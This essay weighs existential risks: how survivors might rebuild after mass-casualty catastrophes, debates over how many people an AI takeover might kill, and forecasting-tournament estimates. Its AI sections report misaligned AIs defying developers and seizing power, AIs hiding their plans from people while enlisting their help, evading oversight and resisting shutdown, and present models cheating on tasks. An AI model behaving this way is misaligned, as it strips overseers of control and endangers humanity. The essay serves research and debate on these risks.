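Survivors would have what Rodriguez, borrowing from Lewis Dartnell's guide to rebuilding civilisation, *The Knowledge*, calls a grace period. They could live on food in shops and warehouses, siphon petrol and take medicine from pharmacies while they learned to feed themselves. These supplies would last billions of people between a few months and a year. Rodriguez expects people to fight over them until few enough remain for the supplies to last a decade or so. With only 800,000 people left, even the scarcest goods would in theory last 50 years, and the main problem would be spoilage.

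She then asks how pessimistic one would have to be to expect extinction. If the 800,000 live in 800 groups of 1,000, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99 per cent risk for each, the chance of extinction is 45 per cent. But Rodriguez thinks groups of that size would have at most a 90 per cent chance of dying out, which lowers the chance of extinction to about 1 in 5,000.

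Rodriguez's estimate of a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction depends mostly on the assumption that each group survives or dies out independently of the others. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a lingering disease, or the failure of every harvest, kills all the groups together, the chance of extinction is at least 2 per cent, about 60 times her estimate, however many groups there are. She acknowledges that shared dangers would make her figures too low, but argues that survivors would scatter to avoid competing for food, and that no drought or epidemic would affect every region equally.

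Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even before allowing for damage to the climate or infrastructure. Parfit's war leaves at least a thousand times as many people. These are rough judgements, though. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, from 80,000 Hours, suggests that she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, yet she reports spending about an hour on natural disasters and one or two on conflict in each of the first two cases. She also leaves out later catastrophes and centuries of stagnation. Her verdicts concern survival, and most of them could be right even if the survivors' descendants never rebuilt an industrial society.

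### Food, skills, fuel and weapons

The 80 million survivors in Parfit's scenario could not all live by hunting and gathering with the simplest tools. Rodriguez cites an estimate that the Earth could support about 10 million people that way. Advanced subsistence farming might support as many as 3 billion. Between 1 and 2 billion people farm for subsistence today, so a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people in every region would leave 10 to 20 million of these farmers.

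Those farmers would have crops that people spent thousands of years breeding from wild plants. Many commercial farmers grow hybrids, whose saved seed gives poorer harvests, but subsistence farmers often save seed from their own crops. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, holds more than a million samples. In simulations by Blanco and colleagues, the share of resources that a society regains after a collapse was one of the factors that mattered most. They treat such vaults, along with "recovery kits" of essential knowledge, as ways to increase that share. Survivors in New Zealand would need a ship to reach Svalbard, so copies in several places would be more useful than one large store.

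Farming also needs a suitable climate. MacAskill, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), finds it hard to see how warming could lead directly to collapse, because temperate regions would suffer less and richer countries could adapt. This argument is reasonable for countries with working governments and trade, but less reassuring for survivors who had lost both and had to start again in a much hotter world.

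Lost skills may be a bigger problem than lost seeds. Rodriguez describes European expeditions whose members starved where local people lived well. Sir John Franklin's crew could not hunt as the Inuit did, and Burke and Wills died in the Australian interior, where local people had learned to prepare a plant called nardoo so that it didn't deplete their vitamin B1. A best-selling survival handbook that Rodriguez checked contained most of the knowledge these explorers had lacked. Survivors would also have knives, lighters and plastic bottles, so they could do without many of the hardest skills.

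An industrial economy requires much more specialised knowledge, and some of it would disappear at once. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of surviving, independently of everyone else. A profession with 10,000 members would keep about 100, but one with only 50 would have about a 60 per cent chance of losing every member. Books would fill some of the gaps, and so many copies exist that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe destroying them all. But *Population after a catastrophe* notes that information about hydroelectric plants doesn't give people the expertise to run them. After the fall of Rome, Europeans largely lost the ability to make Roman concrete for more than a thousand years, even though buildings made of it still stood.

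How long rebuilding takes therefore depends on how much survivors have lost. *How long until recovery after collapse?* divides the original development of civilisation into stages, from hunting and gathering to early farming, then to pre-industrial societies, then to a global industrial civilisation. People who kept their farms and towns would only have to repeat the last stage. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the last ice age, so it seems fairly easy to reinvent. Industrialisation began only once, in Britain, but that is weak evidence that it was a fluke, because it spread too quickly for anyone else to invent it separately. Survivors would at least know that engines and electricity were possible.

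The most common worry about industrialising again is coal. A Happier World warns that easily accessible coal is disappearing, and that 80 million people would find it extremely difficult to industrialise without it. However, if they used as much coal per head as we do today, a deposit that could supply today's world for one year would last them a century. They would still have to reach it without modern mining machines, so the amount near the surface matters more than the total underground.

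Survivors could do some of the work without coal. Ironworkers used charcoal for centuries, and water can drive mills and generators. With so few people, there would be plenty of land for growing timber. Until the scrap steel in abandoned cities rusted away, survivors could also melt it down, which takes less energy than smelting ore and would save them from finding and mining the metal.

Even if rebuilding was slow, natural hazards would probably not wipe out the survivors first. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that the chance of natural extinction is no more than 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, a delay of 10,000 years would add a risk of only about 1 per cent. A very small population might face a higher risk, but the risk would have to be far higher before slow rebuilding alone seriously threatened the species.

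The remaining weapons would also be dangerous because survivors might use them. Rodriguez doubts that people who could barely feed themselves would manage to use nuclear or biological weapons, or that they could reach every scattered group if they did. She is more worried that, if the only habitable land were a region such as Australia, one side might use nuclear weapons without realising that the fallout could kill its own people too. Her reassurance also depends on the survivors remaining poor and isolated. A group that restored transport and communications within a generation would be close to technological recovery, and might still have access to old warheads.

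A Happier World concludes that civilisation would probably not collapse even if 99 per cent of people died, and that the survivors would re-industrialise, though reaching today's level of development could take centuries. The machines, books and experienced people that remained make recovery plausible. Historical cases add little support, since none involved rebuilding an industrial society without outside help.

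### Whether good institutions and values would return

Societies with large populations and impressive technology have often had terrible institutions. According to MacAskill's *End Notes*, many agricultural societies enslaved between 10 and 20 per cent of their people, and the share in the city of Rome may have been 25 to 40 per cent. One historian estimates that over three-quarters of all people alive at the end of the eighteenth century lived in some form of bondage, including serfdom. Fewer than 1 per cent of people lived in a democracy in the early nineteenth century. The worldwide abolition of slavery was therefore as unusual as the Industrial Revolution, and we have only one history from which to judge whether people would achieve it again.

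We can infer little about a society's institutions from the recovery of its population after a catastrophe. In the centuries after the Black Death, serfdom declined in western Europe, while landlords in much of eastern Europe bound their peasants more tightly to the land. Population eventually grew again under both systems, though historians disagree about how much of the difference between them came from the plague.

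Survivors would start with today's values, which is an advantage over their ancestors. But if their preference for small families also lasted, as *Population after a catastrophe* predicts, returning to 8 billion people would probably require a long period of poverty or a major change in values. A recovery in numbers would then be a reason to suspect that values had changed.

Haydn Belfield examines these questions in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment on A Happier World's video, he summarised his conclusion that extinction after a collapse and collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though neither can be ruled out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for future progress than today's.

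Luke Kemp's work suggests how such systems might take hold. Kemp, who wrote *Goliath's Curse* (2025), calls early states "Goliaths" rather than "civilisations", because "civilisation" implies virtue and restraint that they lacked. *Metacrisis Salon #9*, a page about one of his talks, lists three conditions that he thinks have sustained every Goliath: resources that people can loot, weapons that a few can monopolise, and land that others cannot easily leave.

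All three could be present after a catastrophe. Warehouses of grain are easy to seize, an army unit might hold the only working weapons in a region, and a nuclear winter might leave few places where anyone could farm. A pandemic that killed most people but left the land undamaged would be different, because survivors could leave a local tyrant and farm somewhere else. Two catastrophes with the same death toll could therefore lead to very different politics.

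A tyranny over one group of survivors would not necessarily be permanent. A commenter on *irrecoverable collapse* observed that any world government would need advanced technology and a highly organised society. While survivors lived in scattered groups, some could keep or invent better institutions even if others did not. The danger of a worldwide dictatorship would grow as technology returned, so rapid technological recovery is not always evidence that the long-run future is safe.

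Nobody has measured how likely worse values are. *odds of recovering values after collapse*, a 2022 forum question, asked readers to imagine 100 worlds in which 90 per cent of people died and technology later recovered fully. One reader expected worse values in 50 of those worlds, similar values in 20 and better values in 30. Another expected worse values in 69, similar values in 30 and better values in 1. A third thought most modern values would survive if fewer than 99 per cent of people died. These are guesses, but small differences between them matter. If worse values made a future 10 per cent less valuable and better values made it 10 per cent more valuable, the first answer would imply a proportional loss of 2 per cent, the break-even value in the earlier example. The second would imply a loss of nearly 7 per cent, even though technology recovers in every world.

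## AI takeover: who survives and who controls the future

The studies of recovery assume that a catastrophe ends and leaves the survivors free to rebuild. A virus doesn't search for people who have fled to an island, and a war stops when the armies run out of weapons or soldiers. But an AI system with its own aims might pursue the survivors, or keep the land, energy and factories they would need to rebuild.

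In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) says that many longtermists consider AI by far the most likely cause of extinction because humanity could probably survive even a shock that killed most people, but an AI might deliberately remove everyone who stood in its way. Human tyrants, by contrast, usually have goals that require other people to stay alive. Beckstead made an exception for AI in his dual focus for much the same reason.

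AI also separates human survival from control of the future, which usually go together. If a nuclear war killed everyone, nobody would be left to control the future. After an AI takeover, people might live on for millions of years without that control, or they might die out while their machines settled the galaxy.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) describes an attempt to find out whether AI could cause human extinction. He worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, a US research organisation that works on national security. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They counted only the death of every person as extinction, and asked whether an AI could achieve it,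 ignoring whether it would try.

Vermeer and his colleagues looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors, which is consistent with research on nuclear winter. They judged disease a plausible extinction threat, but even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, as in Rodriguez's worst case. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could revive the species, so to cause extinction an AI would still have to act against the survivors.

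He concludes that an AI would find it very hard, though not impossible, to cause human extinction, and that it would not do so by accident. The AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the society that maintained it had gone. The last condition offers some protection while AI depends on human technicians and power stations, but that protection would weaken as robots took over the technicians' work.

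Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that once people lost control they would probably never regain it, so an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. Much of the difficulty Vermeer describes comes from having to eliminate scattered people who can still resist. If the AI already held all the power, their survival would depend mainly on its goals. His claim about accidents also depends on the three threats his team chose. An AI that covered the planet with factories could make it uninhabitable without aiming at extinction.

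The reply still assumes a loss of control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause one. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so the finding may not hold for later systems.

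### Losing control without a disaster

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Sienicki and Sienicki, points out that global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse does not imply extinction. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why people could not stop the process, adapt to it or survive somewhere. An AI need not be conscious or hostile to cause harm on this scale, but showing that it could cause great harm doesn't show that it could kill everyone.

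Permanent disempowerment is distinct from extinction and irreversible collapse. It means that people lose all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it. This could happen without a catastrophe. Governments and companies might hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems made better decisions, until nobody could take back control. People could remain numerous and rich throughout.

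The total chance of reaching any of these outcomes is

P = p × (1 − Q) + d.

Here p is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if it does, and d is the chance of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates. If, for example, p is 4 per cent, Q is 90 per cent and d is 1 per cent, the total chance of reaching one of the three outcomes is about 1.4 per cent, mostly from cases without such a catastrophe.

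They warn against judging safety measures by Q alone. Suppose a measure lowers p from 4 to 1.9 per cent, mostly by preventing catastrophes from which people would have recovered, and lowers the total risk from 1.4 to 1.3 per cent. Q falls from 90 to about 84 per cent even though the world is safer, because the catastrophes that remain are worse on average.

### How many people a takeover might kill

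Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research in 2025, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. By misaligned, he means AIs that defy their developers' intentions and answer to no other group of people. If they took over, he expects about half of the people now alive would die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, but MacAskill recommends them as probably the best thing written on expected deaths.

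| How people might die | Greenblatt's estimate of deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry expands and makes the Earth unliveable | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs actively want to kill people, or do something equivalent | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry has not caused extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |

In the 75 per cent of cases without extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. That adds about 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, which gives his total of roughly half.

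The average death toll can be half of all people even if a toll near half is unlikely. Linch, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, thinks a toll of around 35 per cent is implausible and expects a takeover to kill either fewer than 5 per cent of people or more than 95 per cent.

Greenblatt's definitions also affect the figures. He counts people as dead if, without their consent, an AI alters them so drastically that they become someone else or scans their brains into a computer. People who agree to continue in digital form count as alive. Extinction means that everyone is dead in this sense within 300 years because of the takeover. By this definition, humans would not be extinct if everyone had willingly become digital, although no living members of *Homo sapiens* would remain. They might be extinct if an AI had rewritten everyone's mind without consent, even if their bodies lived on.

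Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from the AIs' industrial growth, which would kill people as a by-product if the AIs did nothing to prevent it. Keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt estimates that the AIs would lose at most a billionth of their eventual resources by doing so, which is consistent with Ord's estimate of how little is lost from a year's delay.

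A very weak wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough. He puts the chance that AIs would have such a wish at about 85 per cent. They might care slightly about people, or expect a reward from others who do, such as aliens they meet later. He also considers acausal trade, a bargain between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices.

He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a weak wish would not be enough to save people. The AIs might be too impatient to wait a month, might be in an industrial race with each other, or might never get round to such a small priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68 per cent chance that people survive the expansion. He raises this to about 75 per cent because some AIs might care much more about people and others might not want to expand quickly.

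Surviving in this way might be grim. An AI with only a slight interest in people might keep them in shelters and destroy the oceans and wildlife, because shelters would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth.

An AI's slight interest in keeping people alive would also do little to protect them during a takeover, when killing many of them might help the takeover succeed. Less capable AIs could be more dangerous here, since human resistance would be a greater threat to them. Failed attempts might also kill many people, so safeguards could save lives even if they didn't prevent an eventual takeover.

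One reader of the notes accepted much of the reasoning but gave no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AIs would care even slightly about people. The reader argued that if developers had made AIs care about people in the right way, the AIs would probably not have taken over. Lowering the estimated chance that AIs care from 85 to 12 per cent makes survival of the industrial expansion unlikely rather than likely, with a chance of about 10 per cent before any adjustments.

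### MacAskill's argument from tiny costs

MacAskill goes further than Greenblatt in his comments on Hutchinson's post, written in May 2026. He estimates that sustaining today's civilisation takes about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that humanity could survive on a small fraction of that. An AI that wanted power could get it without killing everyone, and hunting down the last people would waste effort.

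MacAskill argues that humanity would survive if even a tiny fraction of AIs cared a tiny amount about keeping people alive. They might do so out of something like nostalgia, to study people, or to keep promises they had made to win human allies. They might also suspect that humans were running them in a simulation and watching what they did. He puts the chance that the species lasts beyond 2100, given that AI disempowers humanity, at more than 50 per cent and perhaps 80 per cent or more.

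Having many AIs improves people's chances only if the AIs differ from each other, as with scattered groups of survivors. A thousand copies of a single model would probably either all care about people or all be indifferent to them. If only one AI cared, it would also need enough power to protect people from the others.

The date at which survival is measured also matters, because people who survived until 2100 might have lived under AI rule for only a few decades. Even a 0.1 per cent chance each year that the AIs stopped protecting them would leave them almost no chance of surviving for a million years. The argument that sparing people would take very few of the AIs' resources supports long survival only if the AIs' reason for sparing them lasts.

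### The case that everyone would die

The best-known defenders of the opposite view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They say they meant the book's title as an urgent warning, not a claim of certainty. Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also regards extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt AI development.

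Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts that an AI would have to give up very little to spare people. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would lose it about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the energy it could collect. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he does not send $77 to anyone who asks. The comparison shows that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to do so. MacAskill and Greenblatt agree, which is why they list possible motives for sparing people. But plenty of rich people would spend $77 to save a life in front of them, so we can't infer from the comparison whether an AI would have a motive.

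Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people could not rely on trade to survive, because machines could do anything useful more cheaply. Horses survived the arrival of engines because humans like them. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* makes a similar argument about AIs that value something admirable. An AI that valued truth, for example, would have better ways of finding it than feeding and talking to eight billion people.

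Yudkowsky and Soares respond most directly to the idea that AIs might care slightly about humans in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They doubt that AIs would acquire a preference for conserving people, and expect the AIs' other preferences to distort any that they did acquire. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the parasites that cause animals agony, and an AI that wanted to conserve people might similarly edit them. If it counted every animal as a person, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber us. It might also digitise everyone to save space.

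They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Several leave people alive, so they are better evidence that survivors could have a terrible future than that no one would survive. Greenblatt's broad definition of death would still count some of these cases as deaths.

The remaining disagreement is about what kind of preference an AI would have. Ord estimates that even a month's delay would put more than 100 billion star systems out of reach. An AI that weighed people against stars at any fixed rate would have to value humanity very highly to accept that loss, but one willing to give up a billionth of whatever it owned would easily spare people. Human kindness often works this way, but nobody has shown that an AI's would.

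Today's models provide some evidence for both sides. Hutchinson notes that they understand what people want even from brief, vague instructions, and that their misbehaviour is often intelligible, such as cheating to finish a task. Completely alien goals therefore seem less likely than they did ten years ago. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI which acts nicely 95 per cent of the time need not be 95 per cent nice. Its behaviour in training may be a poor guide to what it would do with far more power and options.

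### Whether extinction is the right dividing line

Greenblatt does not think his estimate should affect decisions much. Whether a takeover has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction, people would lose control and the long-run future would probably be much worse. If the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent and a future under AI control would be worth nothing, the expected loss is 10 per cent of the future's value in both cases, although the overall chance of extinction rises from 1 to 9 per cent.

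Parfit's 80 million survivors matter so much because their descendants might resume human history. People living under permanent AI control could not do that, so their survival would matter much less to anyone mainly concerned with the far future. MacAskill concludes that AI safety is about who will guide the future, since AI would still spread to the stars in nearly every case where it disempowered humanity. He puts the chance of an event before 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars below 1 per cent. He thinks an event before 2100 that meaningfully changes the long-term value of Earth's civilisation is more than 50 per cent likely, or somewhat less likely if the effect has to be predictable. His estimate of below 1 per cent relies partly on his disputed view that another technological species would probably evolve if a disease killed us.

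Survival without control could still be worth a great deal. If AIs left people the Earth for a billion years, all 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's conservative estimate could still happen, but killing the last people would prevent them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats survival without control as the likely outcome, and argues that a superintelligence that chose to preserve humanity's future could do so extremely well within the resources it set aside. Yudkowsky and Soares would still call it a cosmic tragedy to confine humanity to a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars.

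The total view supports their complaint, because the stars could hold far more people than the Earth. Someone who distrusts such enormous sums, or who values humanity's continued existence as Frick does, has more reason to treat extinction as a separate and worse outcome. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (2026) argues that every other effort at resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is true of efforts to protect human institutions, but many of those efforts would be just as useless if people survived with no chance of regaining control.

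The moral worth of the AIs matters as much as who holds power. Torres, in an essay in *Emile P Torres on ethics of human* (2023), uses "final" extinction for the case in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and leaves no successors. Sienicki and Sienicki, like Greaves, allow that human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if successors preserved humanity's prospects.

We can write *a* for the value of an AI-run future as a share of the value of a human-run one, counting a future with nothing in it as zero. Ignoring the lives of any human survivors, a takeover then loses a proportion 1 − *a* of the human-run future's value. If the AIs are unconscious and create no conscious beings, *a* is zero. If they have lives as rich as ours could have been, *a* might be 1 or more, and if they fill the universe with suffering, it is negative.

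Some prominent figures in AI seem untroubled by the prospect of AIs succeeding humans. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be "so bad" if AIs killed everyone and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. It also cites a *New York Times* report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

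Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about all minds, including digital ones, and hope humanity will one day build some. But they doubt that a superintelligence built in haste would be conscious, or that a conscious one would want a universe full of flourishing minds. If, for illustration, there is a 50 per cent chance that the AIs are conscious, and a future run by conscious AIs would be worth a fifth of ours on average, then a is 0.1 and a takeover still destroys 90 per cent of the future's expected value.

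A high value of a would reverse the common ranking of extinction by AI as worse than extinction by disease. On the total view, an AI that killed everyone and then created a good civilisation would do less long-run harm than a disease that killed everyone and left no successor. Both would kill eight billion people, and on a person-affecting view those deaths would be equally bad however well the machines lived afterwards.

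## Forecasts and what they imply for spending

The break-even condition needs two probabilities, one for extinction and one for a catastrophe with survivors, and it helps if the same people estimate both. The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates of both in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead.

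### What the tournament's forecasters expected

The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. A few thousand people might be able to continue the species, so this definition of extinction includes some near-extinctions.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. The median expert gave 20 and 6 per cent. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI.

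Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's estimates. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and disease, so the answers may partly reflect a general attitude to danger.

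We also can't assume that other experts would give the same medians. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement point out that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and that about half of the experts dropped out.

### The Lancet Commission's two threats

Some of these figures reappeared in October 2026, when the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health launched its report in Berlin. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) describes the 17 threats the commission identified. Its co-chair Natalia Kanem said two of them carry a "non-zero risk of human extinction" this century: nuclear war leading to global famine, and malicious use of AI, including to build biological weapons. The others include obesity, poor education and climate change, and the commission expects each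 to take at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100. COVID-19 took about half a billion. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it thought them too unlikely to matter before 2100.

In the commission's report, superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, and AI specialists put it at 3 per cent. Anderson traces both figures to the 2022 tournament, so they do not independently support its results. The tournament's question covered extinction from any use or failure of AI, whereas the commission names only malicious use.

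Suppose extinction would take an average of 40 healthy years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion years in total. A 0.4 per cent chance of extinction is then an expected loss of about 1.3 billion years, and a 3 per cent chance 9.6 billion. The commission thinks better policy could prevent the loss of 23 billion years to obesity. Yet it put nuclear war and malicious AI at the top of its pyramid of threats, according to Hi-News.ru's *Что может уничтожить человечество до 2100 года* (2026), a Russian news article. That ranking makes sense if extinction matters for reasons beyond the healthy years lost by people alive at the time, or if AI disasters short of extinction would add a great deal to the expected loss.

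Some people who work on AI are far more worried than the tournament's specialists. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

### Why these forecasts are hard to check

Humanity has a 94 per cent chance of surviving to 2100 if the experts are right about extinction, and a 99 per cent chance if the superforecasters are right. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity died out, and survival would be only weak evidence about which group was right. Someone who began by giving the two groups equal credence, and then saw humanity survive to 2100, should raise their confidence in the superforecasters only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

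The past provides little help to forecasters. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that it is unclear whether any event in recorded history meets the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. The Black Death, for example, may not qualify because it lasted longer than five years.

The institute therefore used a substitute called reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, in which forecasters were scored on how well they predicted the other participants' answers. Those who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 0.088 per cent among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.38 per cent among all of them. Among AI experts it was 0.24 per cent for the best-scoring fifth, who were only five people, and 3 per cent overall. But the institute warns in a post on the EA Forum that superforecasters scored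 higher mainly because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so a high score may show only that they know their colleagues' opinions.

Questions about AI progress with earlier deadlines give more direct evidence. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI advances that later occurred, while experts gave 24.6 per cent. The wiki also reports that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in 2025. All the forecasts were made before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

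This is a reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI will improve, but not necessarily about whether it will kill everyone. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before they all assumed the same progress, and six times afterwards. Most of their disagreement therefore seems to be about what advanced AI would do. The comparison is rough, because the original estimates were for extinction caused by AI and the later ones were for extinction from any cause.

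The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimated chance of extinction by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

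### Applying the break-even condition

The tournament's catastrophe figures include extinction, so we must subtract it before comparing the two. For the superforecasters, this leaves a 9.05 − 1, or 8.05 per cent, chance of a catastrophe with at least 5,000 survivors. Such catastrophes are a larger danger to the long-run future than extinction if, on average, they would destroy more than 1/8.05, or about 12 per cent, of its value. On the experts' figures, this break-even loss is 6/(20 − 6), or about 43 per cent.

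The table gives the medians for 2100, with the AI experts' estimates where the institute's post provides them.

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe, including extinction | Extinction | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 12% |
| All causes, experts | 20% | 6% | 43% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 22% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 33% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
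| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural hazards, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

AI accounts for most of the difference between the superforecasters' overall figure and their figures for war and disease. If we add up their medians for everything except AI, the break-even loss is only about 1.6 per cent. The forum guesses about survivors' values implied losses of 2 and nearly 7 per cent for a catastrophe that kills 90 per cent of people. The tournament also counts catastrophes that kill as few as 10 per cent, so the average loss is probably smaller, but 1.6 per cent is a low threshold.

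AI catastrophes that leave survivors can also be worth worrying about, even though AI has a high break-even loss. Suppose that a third of them leave people permanently without control, and that the future is then worth nothing. Based on the AI experts' median forecasts, these catastrophes would be at least as large a danger as extinction, and based on the superforecasters' medians, they would be a larger one.

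The nuclear figure may be too high, since it implies that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. That is hard to reconcile with crop models in which more than a billion people still have food after the largest war. A commenter who read the forecasters' reasons also thought they had overestimated the chance of extinction. If only one nuclear catastrophe in 1,000 left so few survivors, the break-even loss would be about 0.1 per cent.

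These calculations also treat medians as if they came from a single person. The median estimates for catastrophe and extinction may come from different forecasters, and medians for separate hazards need not add up to the median for all of them. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction from the listed hazards add up to about 0.47 per cent, less than half of their 1 per cent total. Some of the gap may come from dangers the table leaves out. Using the sums instead of the totals for both extinction and catastrophe lowers their overall break-even loss from 12 to about 6 per cent.

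The break-even loss also depends on the time horizon. For the years up to 2030, the superforecasters gave a 0.85 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction, so the break-even loss was only about 1 per cent.

Someone who gives future people no weight can use the same percentages, but would measure how bad a catastrophe is by the share of humanity it kills instead of the long-run loss. On the superforecasters' medians, extinction accounts for more expected deaths than all other catastrophes only if those kill less than 12 per cent of people on average. The average is probably higher, since each must kill more than 10 per cent to count as a catastrophe. On the experts' medians, however, extinction accounts for more expected deaths unless the other catastrophes kill over 43 per cent on average. Extinction could therefore be the larger danger even for someone like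 Torres, who sees no special significance in the last deaths.

### What people now alive should be willing to pay

When the institute asked the forecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. They may have believed that AI safety was short of money. At the end of the tournament, they divided $50 billion on the assumption that nobody was spending anything yet, and they gave the most to nuclear risk.

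Governments usually decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes by comparing costs with benefits. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that this method already justifies spending much more, even if future generations don't matter at all. They think most voters would reject policy based on the longtermist argument, because if losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today to reduce the risk even slightly.

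They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than the tournament's. For risks over the next 100 years they take Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Treating these as independent gives a total of

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17 per cent.

Spread evenly over the century, the risk is about 1.85 per cent per decade. With a world population below 9 billion, a catastrophe of this size would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident over the same period.

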